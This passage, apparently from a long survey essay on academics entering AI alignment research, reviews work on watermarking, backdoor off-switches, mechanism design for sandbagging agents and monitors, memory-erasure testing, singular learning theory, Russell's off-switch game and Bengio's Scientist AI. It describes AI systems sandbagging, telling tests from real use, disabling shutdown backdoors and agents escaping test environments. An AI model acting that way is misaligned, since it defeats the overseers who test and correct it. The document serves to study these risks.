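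Detection takes more tokens in real text, because the model often gives one next token a probability close to 1, and a token with probability 1 carries no signal. Aaronson proved an upper bound on the number needed, which depends on how unpredictable the text is on average. In tests of a prototype by Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough. The detector doesn't need the model's probabilities. When students in a UC San Diego course implemented the scheme for DNA sequences, only about half the groups got it right, and a common error was to use the probabilities for detection.

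The signal survives small edits because it is a sum over short runs of tokens, but paraphrasing or translation removes it. The claim that the text is unchanged also has a limit, because the same few preceding tokens always produce the same values of *r*. Choices in repeated contexts are therefore correlated, as Miranda Christ points out in her slides at Columbia University. A user who asked for a thousand answers that began the same way might notice the correlation.

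Aaronson said he liked this approach to watermarking partly because it never touches the inside of the neural network, so he could prove things about it. To some extent, then, he chose the problem to suit his methods. But the worry about misuse was real, and because of it the scheme had to leave quality unchanged, work without a database of everyone's conversations and survive light editing. OpenAI never deployed it, but Google DeepMind has put something very similar into Gemini. His methods have therefore proved useful in AI safety, though mostly against cheating and impersonation. Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues tell him that they care about stopping a superintelligence, not about term papers. He answers that watermarking raises the general question of whether an AI's output can be marked so that people always recognize it. Other theorists are now trying to mark the ideas in a text,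 so that the signal would survive translation.

### The argument for proof

In late 2025, Aaronson made a broader argument for theory at UK AISI's alignment workshop. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he said that progress in the field had come almost entirely from trying things and seeing what worked. That is a reasonable way to make AI more capable, because a failed attempt usually shows up as a low score and the researcher can try again. For safety, Aaronson wants proof because, like Yudkowsky, he fears that a method that passes every test could still fail against a superintelligence.

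Aaronson sees the difficulty as one of generalization. Any model that a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it would never help build a biological weapon. It may have said so because it will behave that way after release, or because it recognized the test. He asks how anyone could begin to distinguish these cases without theorems about what a model does on prompts unlike those in its training.

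This is a good reason to want proofs, but less of a reason to expect them. OpenAI recruited Aaronson partly because of results such as IP = PSPACE, a theorem about interactive proofs. It shows that a weak but honest verifier can check the claims of a far more powerful and untrustworthy prover by asking partly random questions. But the claims have to be mathematical, and Aaronson wonders whether stating "this AI will be nice" in mathematics is 90% of the problem.

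In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues published a way to plant a backdoor in certain simple networks that no efficient procedure could find, given standard assumptions in cryptography. Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as a hidden off switch for a dangerous AI. By 2025 other theorists had found technical issues in the original paper, and Aaronson was pointing to a deeper problem. An AI could defeat a backdoor without finding it, by running inside a program that blocks anything resembling a shutdown or by training a successor that lacks the backdoor. Proving that a backdoor can't be found therefore doesn't show that the off switch would work. Aaronson now wants to define a backdoor that an AI can remove only by giving up abilities it wants to keep. This is clearly a different research question, prompted by the safety problem, and he has no theorem that answers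 it.

Another of his problems came from alignment researchers. Paul Christiano asked whether a network's good behavior, when it is very unlikely to arise by chance, always has an explanation that someone can check. Suppose a network produces several numbers for each input, and a catastrophe means that all of them are negative. In a random network, some input will almost certainly cause this. Christiano conjectures that if a network never does this, a short proof can distinguish it from a random one at least 99% of the time. Aaronson doubts this, because the network might avoid the catastrophe for some inscrutable reason. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate, worked out for which networks the question makes sense. In many random networks the output hardly depends on the input, which makes the question trivial or impossible. For networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep, they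 proved that different inputs give nearly unrelated outputs only if the function each neuron applies averages zero on normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common choice, doesn't meet this condition, but subtracting its average of about 0.4 fixes that.

Dunbar and Aaronson have therefore made Christiano's question precise but haven't answered it. Aaronson admits that after a few years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do for alignment, only a collection of problems. For some of them, he plainly started with the method. For example, he proposed a theory of learning in places where a wrong query kills you, modeled on Minesweeper, and said he didn't know whether it would help AI safety. His group now invites alignment researchers to bring it their problems, a sensible safeguard that gives people who know the safety problems more say in which ones the theorists work on.

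### Bergemann and Morris on incentives for AI

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with setting rules so that people with private information and their own aims still produce the result the designer wants. In an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, for instance, nobody gains by misstating what the item is worth to them. In information design, the designer takes the rules as given and chooses what people get to know. Bergemann and Morris helped develop both subjects. With Andrew Koh of Columbia University and Google DeepMind, they published the first paper from their Alignment Project grant in September 2026.

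*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) considers a designer who knows neither what an AI agent prefers nor what it can do. She tests it, then sets its permissions or rewards based on the result. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose (sandbagging), but a weak agent can't pass a test that is beyond it. The agent also acts after the test, so it could misreport its abilities and then disobey. The paper proves a version of the revelation principle for this setting. If the designer can achieve something with a complicated procedure, she can also achieve it by asking the agent about its preferences and abilities and telling it what to do, under rules that make honesty and obedience its best choice.

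In their simplest example, the right action is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the human loses the square of any error. The agent knows θ but prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. It can take any action up to its capability *c*, and the designer can impose a lower cap. If she knew *c* and *b*, her best choice would be

Best cap = min(*c*, 1 − *b*)

The table gives invented numbers for two situations.

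| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent better aligned | *c* = 0.8, *b* = 0.4, best cap 0.6 | *c* = 1, *b* = 0.1, best cap 0.9 |
| Strong agent worse aligned | *c* = 0.8, *b* = 0.1, best cap 0.8 | *c* = 1, *b* = 0.4, best cap 0.6 |

If the strong agent is better aligned, the designer can give each agent its best cap, because the strong agent has no reason to pretend to be weak and the weak one can't pretend to be strong. If the strong agent is worse aligned, it will fail the test on purpose to get the looser cap of 0.8. The designer then does best to ignore the test and give both agents the same cap, about 0.71 if they are equally common. Bergemann and colleagues prove this in general for a designer who can only set caps. The second case, where more capable systems are worse aligned, is the one that people worried about catastrophe fear most.

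They also study a weak AI that monitors a stronger one, when both are biased. The monitor can see the strong agent's bias and chooses that agent's rewards from a menu. Each set of rewards cancels one bias and includes bait, an extreme action that tempts the strong agent only if the monitor has misreported the agent's bias. The monitor would lose more from the extreme action than it could gain by lying, so it tells the truth, and the strong agent does exactly what the human wants. The designer only has to know how large the monitor's bias could be. But the proof assumes that the monitor sees the strong agent's bias exactly, and a strong agent that concealed its reasoning would defeat the scheme. Few developers would also want to rely on bait that makes a powerful AI do something extreme whenever its monitor errs.

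"Memory design", as UK AISI describes it, is the part of the project that depends most on the agent being an AI. A developer can erase an AI's memory between tasks, which an employer can't do to a worker. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, had already proposed to use this to keep an AI from knowing whether a task is real or how many times it has done it before. Suppose the developer runs *N* tests, then one real task, and cancels the real task if the AI misbehaves in any test. An AI that can't tell these runs apart has to misbehave with the same probability *q* in each. Then

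Chance of real harm = *q* × (1 − *q*)^*N*

With nine tests, this peaks at about 4%, when *q* is one in ten, and with 99 tests it peaks at 0.4%. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024), enough tests can screen out or discipline a misaligned AI arbitrarily well.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI can't tell a test from a real task, since current models often can. Bergemann and colleagues leave the question of how to keep the AI uncertain to future work, though they cite evidence that whether a model believes it is being tested depends on how realistic the test is. The first paper therefore contains little of the memory design promised in the grant.

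The work partly passes the test for a good transfer. Since at least 1986, economists have studied claims that people can conceal but not fake, and they have long known how to set limits for a biased agent. But Bergemann and colleagues had to combine these ideas and extend an older theorem to agents whose possible actions are unknown. They also use the fact that a developer can raise rewards in training without spending money, unlike an auctioneer who pays bidders to be honest. In theory, this lets the developer get any outcome she wants from several AI agents that hold different beliefs about one another.

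Some of their terms have lost a lot in translation. They use "interpretability" for how narrowly the designer can estimate the AI's bias, so that with no controls the average loss is

Average loss = (average bias)² + variance of the bias

An AI whose bias is certainly 0.3 causes an average loss of 0.09, while one whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.6 causes an average loss of 0.18. This is a reasonable measure of what knowing the bias is worth, but it doesn't help anyone find the bias in a neural network. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylized and report no experiments. The paper spread widely on social media, according to Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, but that doesn't show that anyone has used it. An obvious next step would be to give real models an incentive to sandbag and test whether a cap that rises with capability removes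 that incentive.

Incentives also work only where someone can check the result. A commenter on *Alignment as Equilibrium Design*, which presents alignment as a problem of incentives and correction, pointed out that getting good behavior even when we can't check it requires thinking about how a model generalizes. Aaronson wants theorems about how models generalize.

### Energy Conserving Descent

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of its errors. Most training methods resemble a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball loses energy and settles in a valley, but the loss there can still be too high, and it is hard to predict which valley the ball will reach. De Luca and Silverstein proposed removing the friction in *Born-Infeld (BI) for AI* (2022). They took the idea from a theory of the early universe and called the method Energy Conserving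 Descent (ECD).

In a simple version, the ball becomes heavier as the loss falls. Let *F* be the current loss, *F*₀ the lowest loss the researcher expects and η a number she chooses. The mass is (*F* − *F*₀)^(−η). Since the energy never changes,

Speed ∝ (*F* − *F*₀)^(η/2)

If η is 2, a ball ten times closer to the target loss moves ten times more slowly. It can't stop in a valley where the loss is high, because it still has energy there. It spends most of its time where the loss is low.

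This also makes the outcome predictable. If the motion is chaotic enough, the ball forgets where it started, and physicists can calculate how likely it is to be at any particular setting of the *d* parameters:

Probability density ∝ (*F* − *F*₀)^(−η*d*/2)

With two parameters and η = 2, a setting whose loss is 0.1 above the target is 100 times as likely as one whose loss is 1 above it. De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein (2023) explain in *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* that a larger η concentrates the results further. Wide, flat valleys also get more of the probability because they contain more settings.

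The prediction holds only if the ball has had time to explore. De Luca and Silverstein compare the problem to a box with a tiny hole into a much larger space. Most of the space is outside the box, but a particle inside might take practically forever to find the hole. They give reasons to think training is easier than this, but no general guarantee.

De Luca, Nachman and colleagues (2025) applied ECD successfully to particle physics in *Optimizers for Stabilizing Likelihood-free Inference*, but it did badly on transformers, the networks behind current language models. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) found a likely reason in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*. Parts of a transformer's attention mechanism can rotate together without changing the transformer's output. In physics, every continuous symmetry of this kind implies a conserved quantity,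 in this case angular momentum, so the ball can waste energy on spinning and have less left for moving downhill. Silverstein and her colleagues broke the symmetry by adding random numbers inside the attention mechanism and redrawing them for each batch of training data.

In a model with 124 million parameters, the fix reduced ECD's loss from 3.93 to 3.35, close to the 3.33 of SOAP, a leading method that needs more memory. But Silverstein and colleagues did only a few runs. When they gave the network a more common type of neuron, ECD reached a loss of 3.17 without the fix, and the fix improved it by only about 0.03. The effect on logic puzzles wasn't statistically significant.

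So far, De Luca and Silverstein's method has determined which problems they work on. They developed ECD for optimization in general, and later had to change it because of transformers, not safety. The 2026 paper often uses the word "alignment" in the geometric sense of whether two vectors point in the same direction.

To steer a model toward safety, Silverstein and Ganguli would first have to show that the probability formula holds in large networks. Even then, the formula predicts only loss, not behavior. An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest during training could have the same loss, and the formula would assign a higher probability to whichever was in the wider valley. UK AISI says the project will examine whether ECD can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones. If simpler solutions are in wider valleys, ECD would by default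 be more likely to reach the misaligned ones, and the researchers would have to reverse that tendency. They would also need a way to recognize an aligned solution, because physics doesn't provide one.

### Murfet and singular learning theory

Daniel Murfet moved from mathematics to alignment in stages. His University of Melbourne profile, *Dr Daniel MURFET*, lists papers from 2015 to 2018 on subjects unrelated to AI, such as matrix factorizations. His website, The Rising Sea, dates *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* to October 2020, so he was applying geometry to neural networks well before Timaeus, the safety organization where he now directs research, began to take shape in 2023. *Announcing Timaeus* describes his approach as a natural bridge between alignment and existing sciences such as mathematics and physics.

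Singular learning theory, developed by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe, deals with models in which many different parameter settings produce the same behavior. Neural networks are like this. The theory measures how tightly a solution constrains the parameters with a number λ, the learning coefficient. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like

Volume ∝ ε^λ

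Suppose a model has two parameters, *u* and *v*. If the loss is *u*² + *v*², the good settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (*u* + *v*)², raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount changes nothing, so the good settings form a strip. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Halving ε therefore shrinks the disc's area by half and the strip's by about 29%.

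A low λ therefore means a simple solution with plenty of slack. If solutions *A* and *B* fit *n* training examples equally well, the theory predicts that Bayesian learning will prefer the simpler one by odds of roughly

Odds of *A* to *B* ≈ *n*^(λ_B − λ_A)

With 1,000 examples and a difference of 2, the odds are about a million to one. This matters for alignment because two models can do equally well in training and behave differently afterward, and the formula indicates which one training should favor. This relies on ordinary training behaving roughly like Bayesian learning, which is still a hypothesis.

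In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to use the theory to choose what a model learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether strings of parentheses were correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of each symbol in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every example right by checking the nesting or just by counting each symbol. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the λ of the two solutions, then added more examples that should favor one of them.

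With the original data, models classified 31% of the missing strings correctly on average, because most had learned to count. When Wang and Murfet added strings that were almost nested, which made the nesting solution more complex, all 100 new models learned to count. To favor nesting instead, they added strings with almost equal numbers of each symbol, and the average rose to about 50%. They had expected these strings to make the counting solution more complex, but the strings made the nesting solution simpler. They also changed how much weight certain tokens had in training a language model with 3 million parameters, which sped up or almost prevented the formation of a circuit that continues phrases from earlier in the text.

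Wang and Murfet had to adapt Watanabe's theory to address a safety question in these experiments. The theory describes what a model will learn from given data, and they use it in reverse to find data that will make a model learn what they want. They had a big advantage in the parentheses task, though, because they knew both solutions in advance and had examples of each. Repeating the experiment on a large scale would require a trained model known to be honest and another known to be pretending, which nobody has.

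In November 2026, three researchers at UCLA carried out an independent check in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026). They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, matches brackets. They switched off each of its 144 components in turn to see how much each one mattered, then tested whether estimates of λ ranked the components in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 on artificial strings of brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text.

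Ji and colleagues also found that the usual method of estimating λ, which is supposed to explore parameter values close to the trained model's, strayed too far in Pythia-1B. It moved each parameter by several times its normal size and changed the model's predictions. Some earlier estimates for large models may therefore not describe the solution the model had learned. When Ji and colleagues stayed close enough to preserve the predictions, ordinary curvature, which statisticians have measured for decades, accounted for almost all of the estimate. In one typical setting, the correction beyond curvature was about 0.03%. The geometry that drew Murfet to neural networks may matter less in practice than the theory suggests, at least for this model and task.

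Still, his work has gone further than the economics or the physics in connecting a theory to what a model learns, and other researchers have begun to test it. It could also help Silverstein and Ganguli, who could train small transformers on Wang and Murfet's parentheses with ECD, use the probability formula to predict what share will learn to count, and compare the prediction with the result. If the two matched, ECD would have predicted a difference in behavior between models that performed equally well in training, which it would have to do to be useful for safety.

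## New agendas: assistance games and Scientist AI

Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio each proposed a new kind of AI to avoid what they considered dangerous about the usual way of building it. Russell wants machines that are unsure what people want and try to find out. Bengio wants a machine that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Both reused much of their earlier work, so their agendas were not entirely new.

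### Russell's objection to fixed objectives

AI researchers have traditionally given a machine a fixed objective and tried to make it as good as possible at achieving it. Russell's textbook teaches this approach, but he came to think it becomes more dangerous as machines improve, because people are bad at writing down what they want. The textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again. The owner can switch this robot off, but a much more capable one would have a reason to stop her, since it collects no reward while it is off.

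The machine could instead work out the objective by watching people. Russell had published on this since 1998 under the name inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes someone's behavior and infers what reward she must be maximizing. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, described two flaws in this approach. The first is that a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of getting the person what she wants. The second flaw is harder to fix. The standard method assumes that the person behaves as efficiently as she would alone, but someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher because she never stops to show where she keeps the spare supplies.

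Their solution was a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now often call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the human knows the number θ on which it depends. She therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either behavior. In one of their examples the two players make office supplies, and

Reward = θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

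The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot doesn't know her preference. If she acts as she would alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot concludes that she likes paperclips and makes 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each, her items are worth 1, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 from the robot's.

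Games in which two players hold different information can be extremely hard to solve. This one is easier because θ is the only information the players don't share, so the game can be reduced to a single decision-maker's problem. Even that problem took too long to solve for all but tiny examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), also from Russell's group, introduced a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't assume a perfectly rational human. In the larger problems this method could solve, the human still taught the robot through her actions, and the robot still interpreted them as teaching.

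### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, then asked when such a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know how much its planned action is worth to her. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait. If it waits, she can allow the action or switch the robot off, and switching it off is worth 0 to her.

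Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and that she knows which.

Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Wait for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because she will allow the action only if it is good. If *U* is the action's value, the general formula for how much waiting adds to the robot's next-best option is

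Gain from waiting = min(E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0))

The first term is the benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. Here they are 6 and 8, so the gain is 6. The gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. This closely resembles the decision theory result that free information can't make a decision worse on average.

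Soares and others had earlier tried to adjust a machine's objective so that it would accept being switched off. At best, this made the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off, whereas the robot in Russell's game prefers to leave the switch working.

For this to hold, the robot has to aim at the human's good and be unsure what that requires. The human has to understand what the robot plans to do, know whether it is good, and choose accordingly. Waiting also has to have no downside.

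Even if the human in the example chose wrongly 20% of the time, waiting would be worth 3.2, and it would remain the best option until she was wrong about 43% of the time. But a robot that put the chance of a good outcome at 90% would expect 7 from acting immediately and 9 from waiting for a perfect human. It would act without asking if it thought she was wrong more than about 18% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think that some machines should overrule people. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. This seems right for toddlers, but a machine far more capable than we are might treat all of us as about as reliable as toddlers.

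The robot's expected gain from waiting also shrinks toward zero as it becomes surer of what people want, even if it has learned the wrong thing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game with Nature picking the action's value first, which makes it clearer that the robot can rely only on its own belief. If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it expects to gain nothing by waiting, however often the true value is −20. If it also thinks the human sometimes makes mistakes, it will act immediately. A defender could answer that designers should make the robot keep some doubt. Even a robot that knew the human's preferences exactly might need to ask, because the human might know a fact about the world that it doesn't.

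A more basic difficulty is that the game takes the robot's aim for granted. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that if we could characterize the correct reward function, we could program it into a machine. But companies now train a model to imitate human text and then reward it for answers that people approve of, which doesn't give them direct control over its aims. Russell's results describe how a machine with the right aim and the right uncertainty about human preferences would behave, but researchers still have to find a way to train one.

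### How Scientist AI would work

Bengio traces the danger to goals that nobody chose. He argues that a model that imitates people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for its effect on users adds to the danger. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* notes that the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026 had also coordinated toward goals nobody had specified. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with coauthors, sets out his alternative, Scientist AI, a system that tries to understand the world without trying to change it. According to LawZero's *Research*, agency requires intelligence, goals and some means of acting on the world, and Scientist AI should have a lot of intelligence but little of the other two.

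*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. Before training, software would rewrite the data to keep track of who said what. A web page on which the Flat Earth Society says that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become a record that the society said so in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. The software would enter only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts. When someone makes a claim, the system has to consider, as one possible explanation, that they made it because it is true.

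Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim starts with a 10% chance of being true, and that a website would publish it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Once the website has published it,

Chance that the claim is true = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

A model that imitated the website would simply repeat the claim. Scientist AI should answer 31%.

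The system has a proposer, the Explainer, and a verifier, the Predictor. The Predictor can answer an easy question directly. For a harder one, the Explainer generates statements that might bear on the answer, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is and what would follow from it. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might generate a sketch of a proof. The conjecture becomes more credible if the steps become more credible. The Explainer can generate speculative ideas because the Predictor should give a bad idea a low probability, and training penalizes inconsistent sets of probabilities.

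Training must also ignore what happens after people use the Predictor's answers, so the Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward for those effects. It could predict that a warning would cause a bank run, but training would not reward it for causing or preventing the run. Formally, training must treat two Predictors alike if they differ only in which of two equally likely futures they would bring about.

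Separate code, which people can inspect, takes any actions. Before it releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how much the answer would add to the risk of some harm that the designers have specified. If *p*₁ is the probability of harm with the answer and *p*₀ the probability without it,

Added risk = ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

An answer that raised the probability from 0.1% to 1% would score about 2.3, and one that raised it from 50% to 51% would score 0.04. The code withholds any answer whose score reaches a threshold, so the guardrail is most sensitive to answers that make a rare disaster several times more likely. LawZero also wants to use the guardrail to check the actions of other companies' AI agents.

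### The safety argument

Bengio and colleagues argue that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To help bring about a catastrophe that is hard to cause, a Predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Few networks would do that by accident, and nothing in the training rewards it. They prove that

Chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

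They group all possible untrained Predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

The inequality is simple algebra. The more important question is whether *R* and *C* are small, which the paper supports with arguments rather than measurements. *C* could be large if the features that make a network good at predicting also tend to make it pursue goals. The paper argues that any such link would be accidental, since training never rewards the pursuit of a goal. This may not do much to persuade people who worry about hidden goals, since they mostly agree that nobody rewards such goals on purpose.

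### LawZero's money and results

Bengio started LawZero inside Mila, the Quebec AI institute he also founded. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts LawZero's first donations at $40 million, probably the Canadian-dollar equivalent of the nearly US$30 million reported earlier. The donors include the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* that Canada signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to support a fundraising campaign that would expand LawZero to more than 200 staff.

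In September, Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* says LawZero has secured C$300 million, though LawZero (2026) says "up to" that amount. The funding could be several times what the Alignment Project had for all 60 of its grants. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and get computing power from two Canadian data center companies. It became a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but resisting that pressure may be harder now that two governments could provide most of its money.

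The main results up to late 2026 are theoretical. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the data has to achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it. They also don't want to start the Predictor from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned from text that nobody rewrote. However, they suggest that adapting one could provide some early evidence on whether the approach works.

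In one LawZero experiment, researchers disturbed an existing model's internal activity while it processed one of several sentences, then asked it which one. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters often answered perfectly, and could learn to tell two kinds of disturbance apart. Developers have used one kind in training and sometimes use the other when a model is running, so a model might be able to tell whether it is in training. This supports Bengio's worry about current models, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI will work.

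Bengio has become much more hopeful. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he was very confident people could build AI without hidden goals, though he admitted that few others who work on catastrophic risk agree.

### Objections to Scientist AI

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program. The program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, carries out the one most likely to succeed, and starts again. Suppose the goal is to break into a bank's computers, and the predictor gives three plans a 5%, 20% and 60% chance of success. The program would carry out the third plan. It pursues a goal even if the predictor has none, and it becomes more dangerous as the predictions improve.

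Bengio and colleagues accept this. Their argument covers goals that arise inside the Predictor, but not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. The guardrail should refuse to rate the plans for the bank, but a thief who copied the whole system could delete the guardrail. LawZero is also working on its own agents, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The design still has an advantage, because people can read a goal that someone wrote into a program but would have to guess at one that training put into a network. Bengio also looks to politics for part of the answer. He told Goldman that LawZero's board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, should help keep the technology from becoming "a tool of domination."

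Predictions can also affect the world even when the predictor has no preference about the result. If everyone trusts the Predictor and it gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it gives a 5% chance, the bank may survive. Both predictions could be accurate, so the system needs a way to choose between them. In Bengio's design, the separate code chooses by explicit rules, such as a preference for the safer answer. This keeps the choice visible, but the whole system still steers events a little, in a direction set by whoever writes the rules.

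A network might also encode beliefs that don't appear in its output. Alignment researchers call the problem of extracting them "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues say they have only partly solved it. They argue that a hidden goal would either show up in the Explainer's statements or cause a pattern of wrong answers that training penalizes. But training error is averaged over a huge number of questions, so a few well-chosen wrong answers might hardly change it. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. Designers would still have to define harm, which Bengio and colleagues call a very difficult question.

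The guarantee also covers only dangers for which the data contain some evidence. A Predictor that fails to mention any other danger still counts as safe. The guardrail assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in a hospital emergency.

Companies may not want Scientist AI even if it works. Bengio said at Davos in 2025 that companies were investing in agents because "that's where they can make the fast buck." Offering Scientist AI as a guardrail for those agents is a sensible response, since it doesn't require the companies to stop building them. But the Predictor would then have to understand the most capable agents' actions well enough to foresee any harm, and LawZero would have to keep up with far richer developers while using a training method that nobody has yet shown to work at scale.

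### What each of them kept

| | Russell | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Inferring rewards from behavior; machines that maximize expected reward | Neural networks; probabilistic inference; step-by-step reasoning |
| Dropped | The fixed objective; the robot as a passive observer | Imitating text; rewarding answers for pleasing people |
| Added | A human who teaches; a reason to accept being switched off | Tracking of sources; training that ignores consequences; the guardrail |
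| Time taken | About two years, from public warnings in 2014 to the papers of 2016 | About two years, from 2023 to the 2025 proposal, and another year and a half to the safety argument |

Russell's change was mathematically small. His older method is the special case of the assistance game in which the human acts as if the robot weren't there. He also kept the idea that a rational machine maximizes expected reward, which some people would say is the real source of the danger. But he gave up the assumption that designers can give the machine its objective, which was common in his field and appeared in his own textbook. The change also took longer than the two years suggest, because by 2016 he had spent 18 years publishing on how to infer rewards. A professor without that background would probably have needed much longer.

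Bengio gave up more, since he wants to do without both steps companies now use to train the leading models. His replacement still draws heavily on what he knew. The Explainer, for example, continues his earlier work on deliberate reasoning. Safety researchers had also long discussed "oracles", machines that only answer questions, but they mostly asked how to confine a superintelligence that already had goals, while Bengio and colleagues ask how to train one that never acquires any.

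Russell concluded that machines should infer what people want, and Bengio that they should reason with probabilities. Each had worked on his approach for years before he worried much about safety, but that is only weak evidence of streetlighting. Both also changed what would count as success. Russell's earlier algorithms succeeded if they recovered a person's reward from her behavior, while the robot in the off-switch game succeeds if it lets her switch it off when she should. Before 2023, a more accurate Predictor would have satisfied Bengio, but now he also needs to show that the Predictor isn't trying to achieve anything.

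## Doctoral students as a reason for faculty to change direction

Dylan Hadfield-Menell was first author on the 2016 papers about assistance games and the off switch, which he wrote with Russell while a doctoral student at Berkeley. A professor can hardly redirect a research program unless some of the group's students want to work on the new topic. Students who care about AI safety might also draw a professor into the field. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because professors who have already decided to change direction also look for students who care about AI safety.

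### How a student could move a professor

Professors compete for good applicants. Suppose a machine learning professor can take two doctoral students a year, and three of her five best applicants want to work on AI safety. If she turns them away, they will go to a rival. She may well accept one and think of the student's topic as a side project.

Some doctoral students bring their own funding as well as a topic, so their advisers don't have to fit the topic to their own grants. Bailey, for example, began a doctorate at Stanford after doing research at the Berkeley center that Russell founded, and had fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Stanford. Nothing suggests that he changed his advisers' direction.

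Professors can also learn a new field by supervising a student in it. Weekly one-hour meetings over five years add up to about 200 hours of discussion, and the professor reads every draft. Hill and colleagues' results suggest that newcomers to a field benefit from a coauthor who already knows it, and a well-prepared student could be that coauthor.

Students can also influence a professor after they leave, and the professor has good reason to listen, having watched them think for years. Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, asked the question about neural networks that Aaronson and Dunbar made precise. He founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, and Aaronson's group now works closely with its staff. Outside AI safety, Ken Ono, who had advised 35 doctoral students, similarly moved to a former student's startup. His new salary is close to his old one, though he also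 has shares, according to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*.

### Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri

Clark Barrett at Stanford is the closest thing to a documented case of a professor changing direction because of a current student. He works on automated reasoning, which uses software to settle logical questions. One branch, SMT solving, determines whether any values satisfy a list of conditions. Given *x* > 3 and *x* + 2 < 5, a solver would report that no number works. Engineers can use the same method to prove that a program never reaches a forbidden state.

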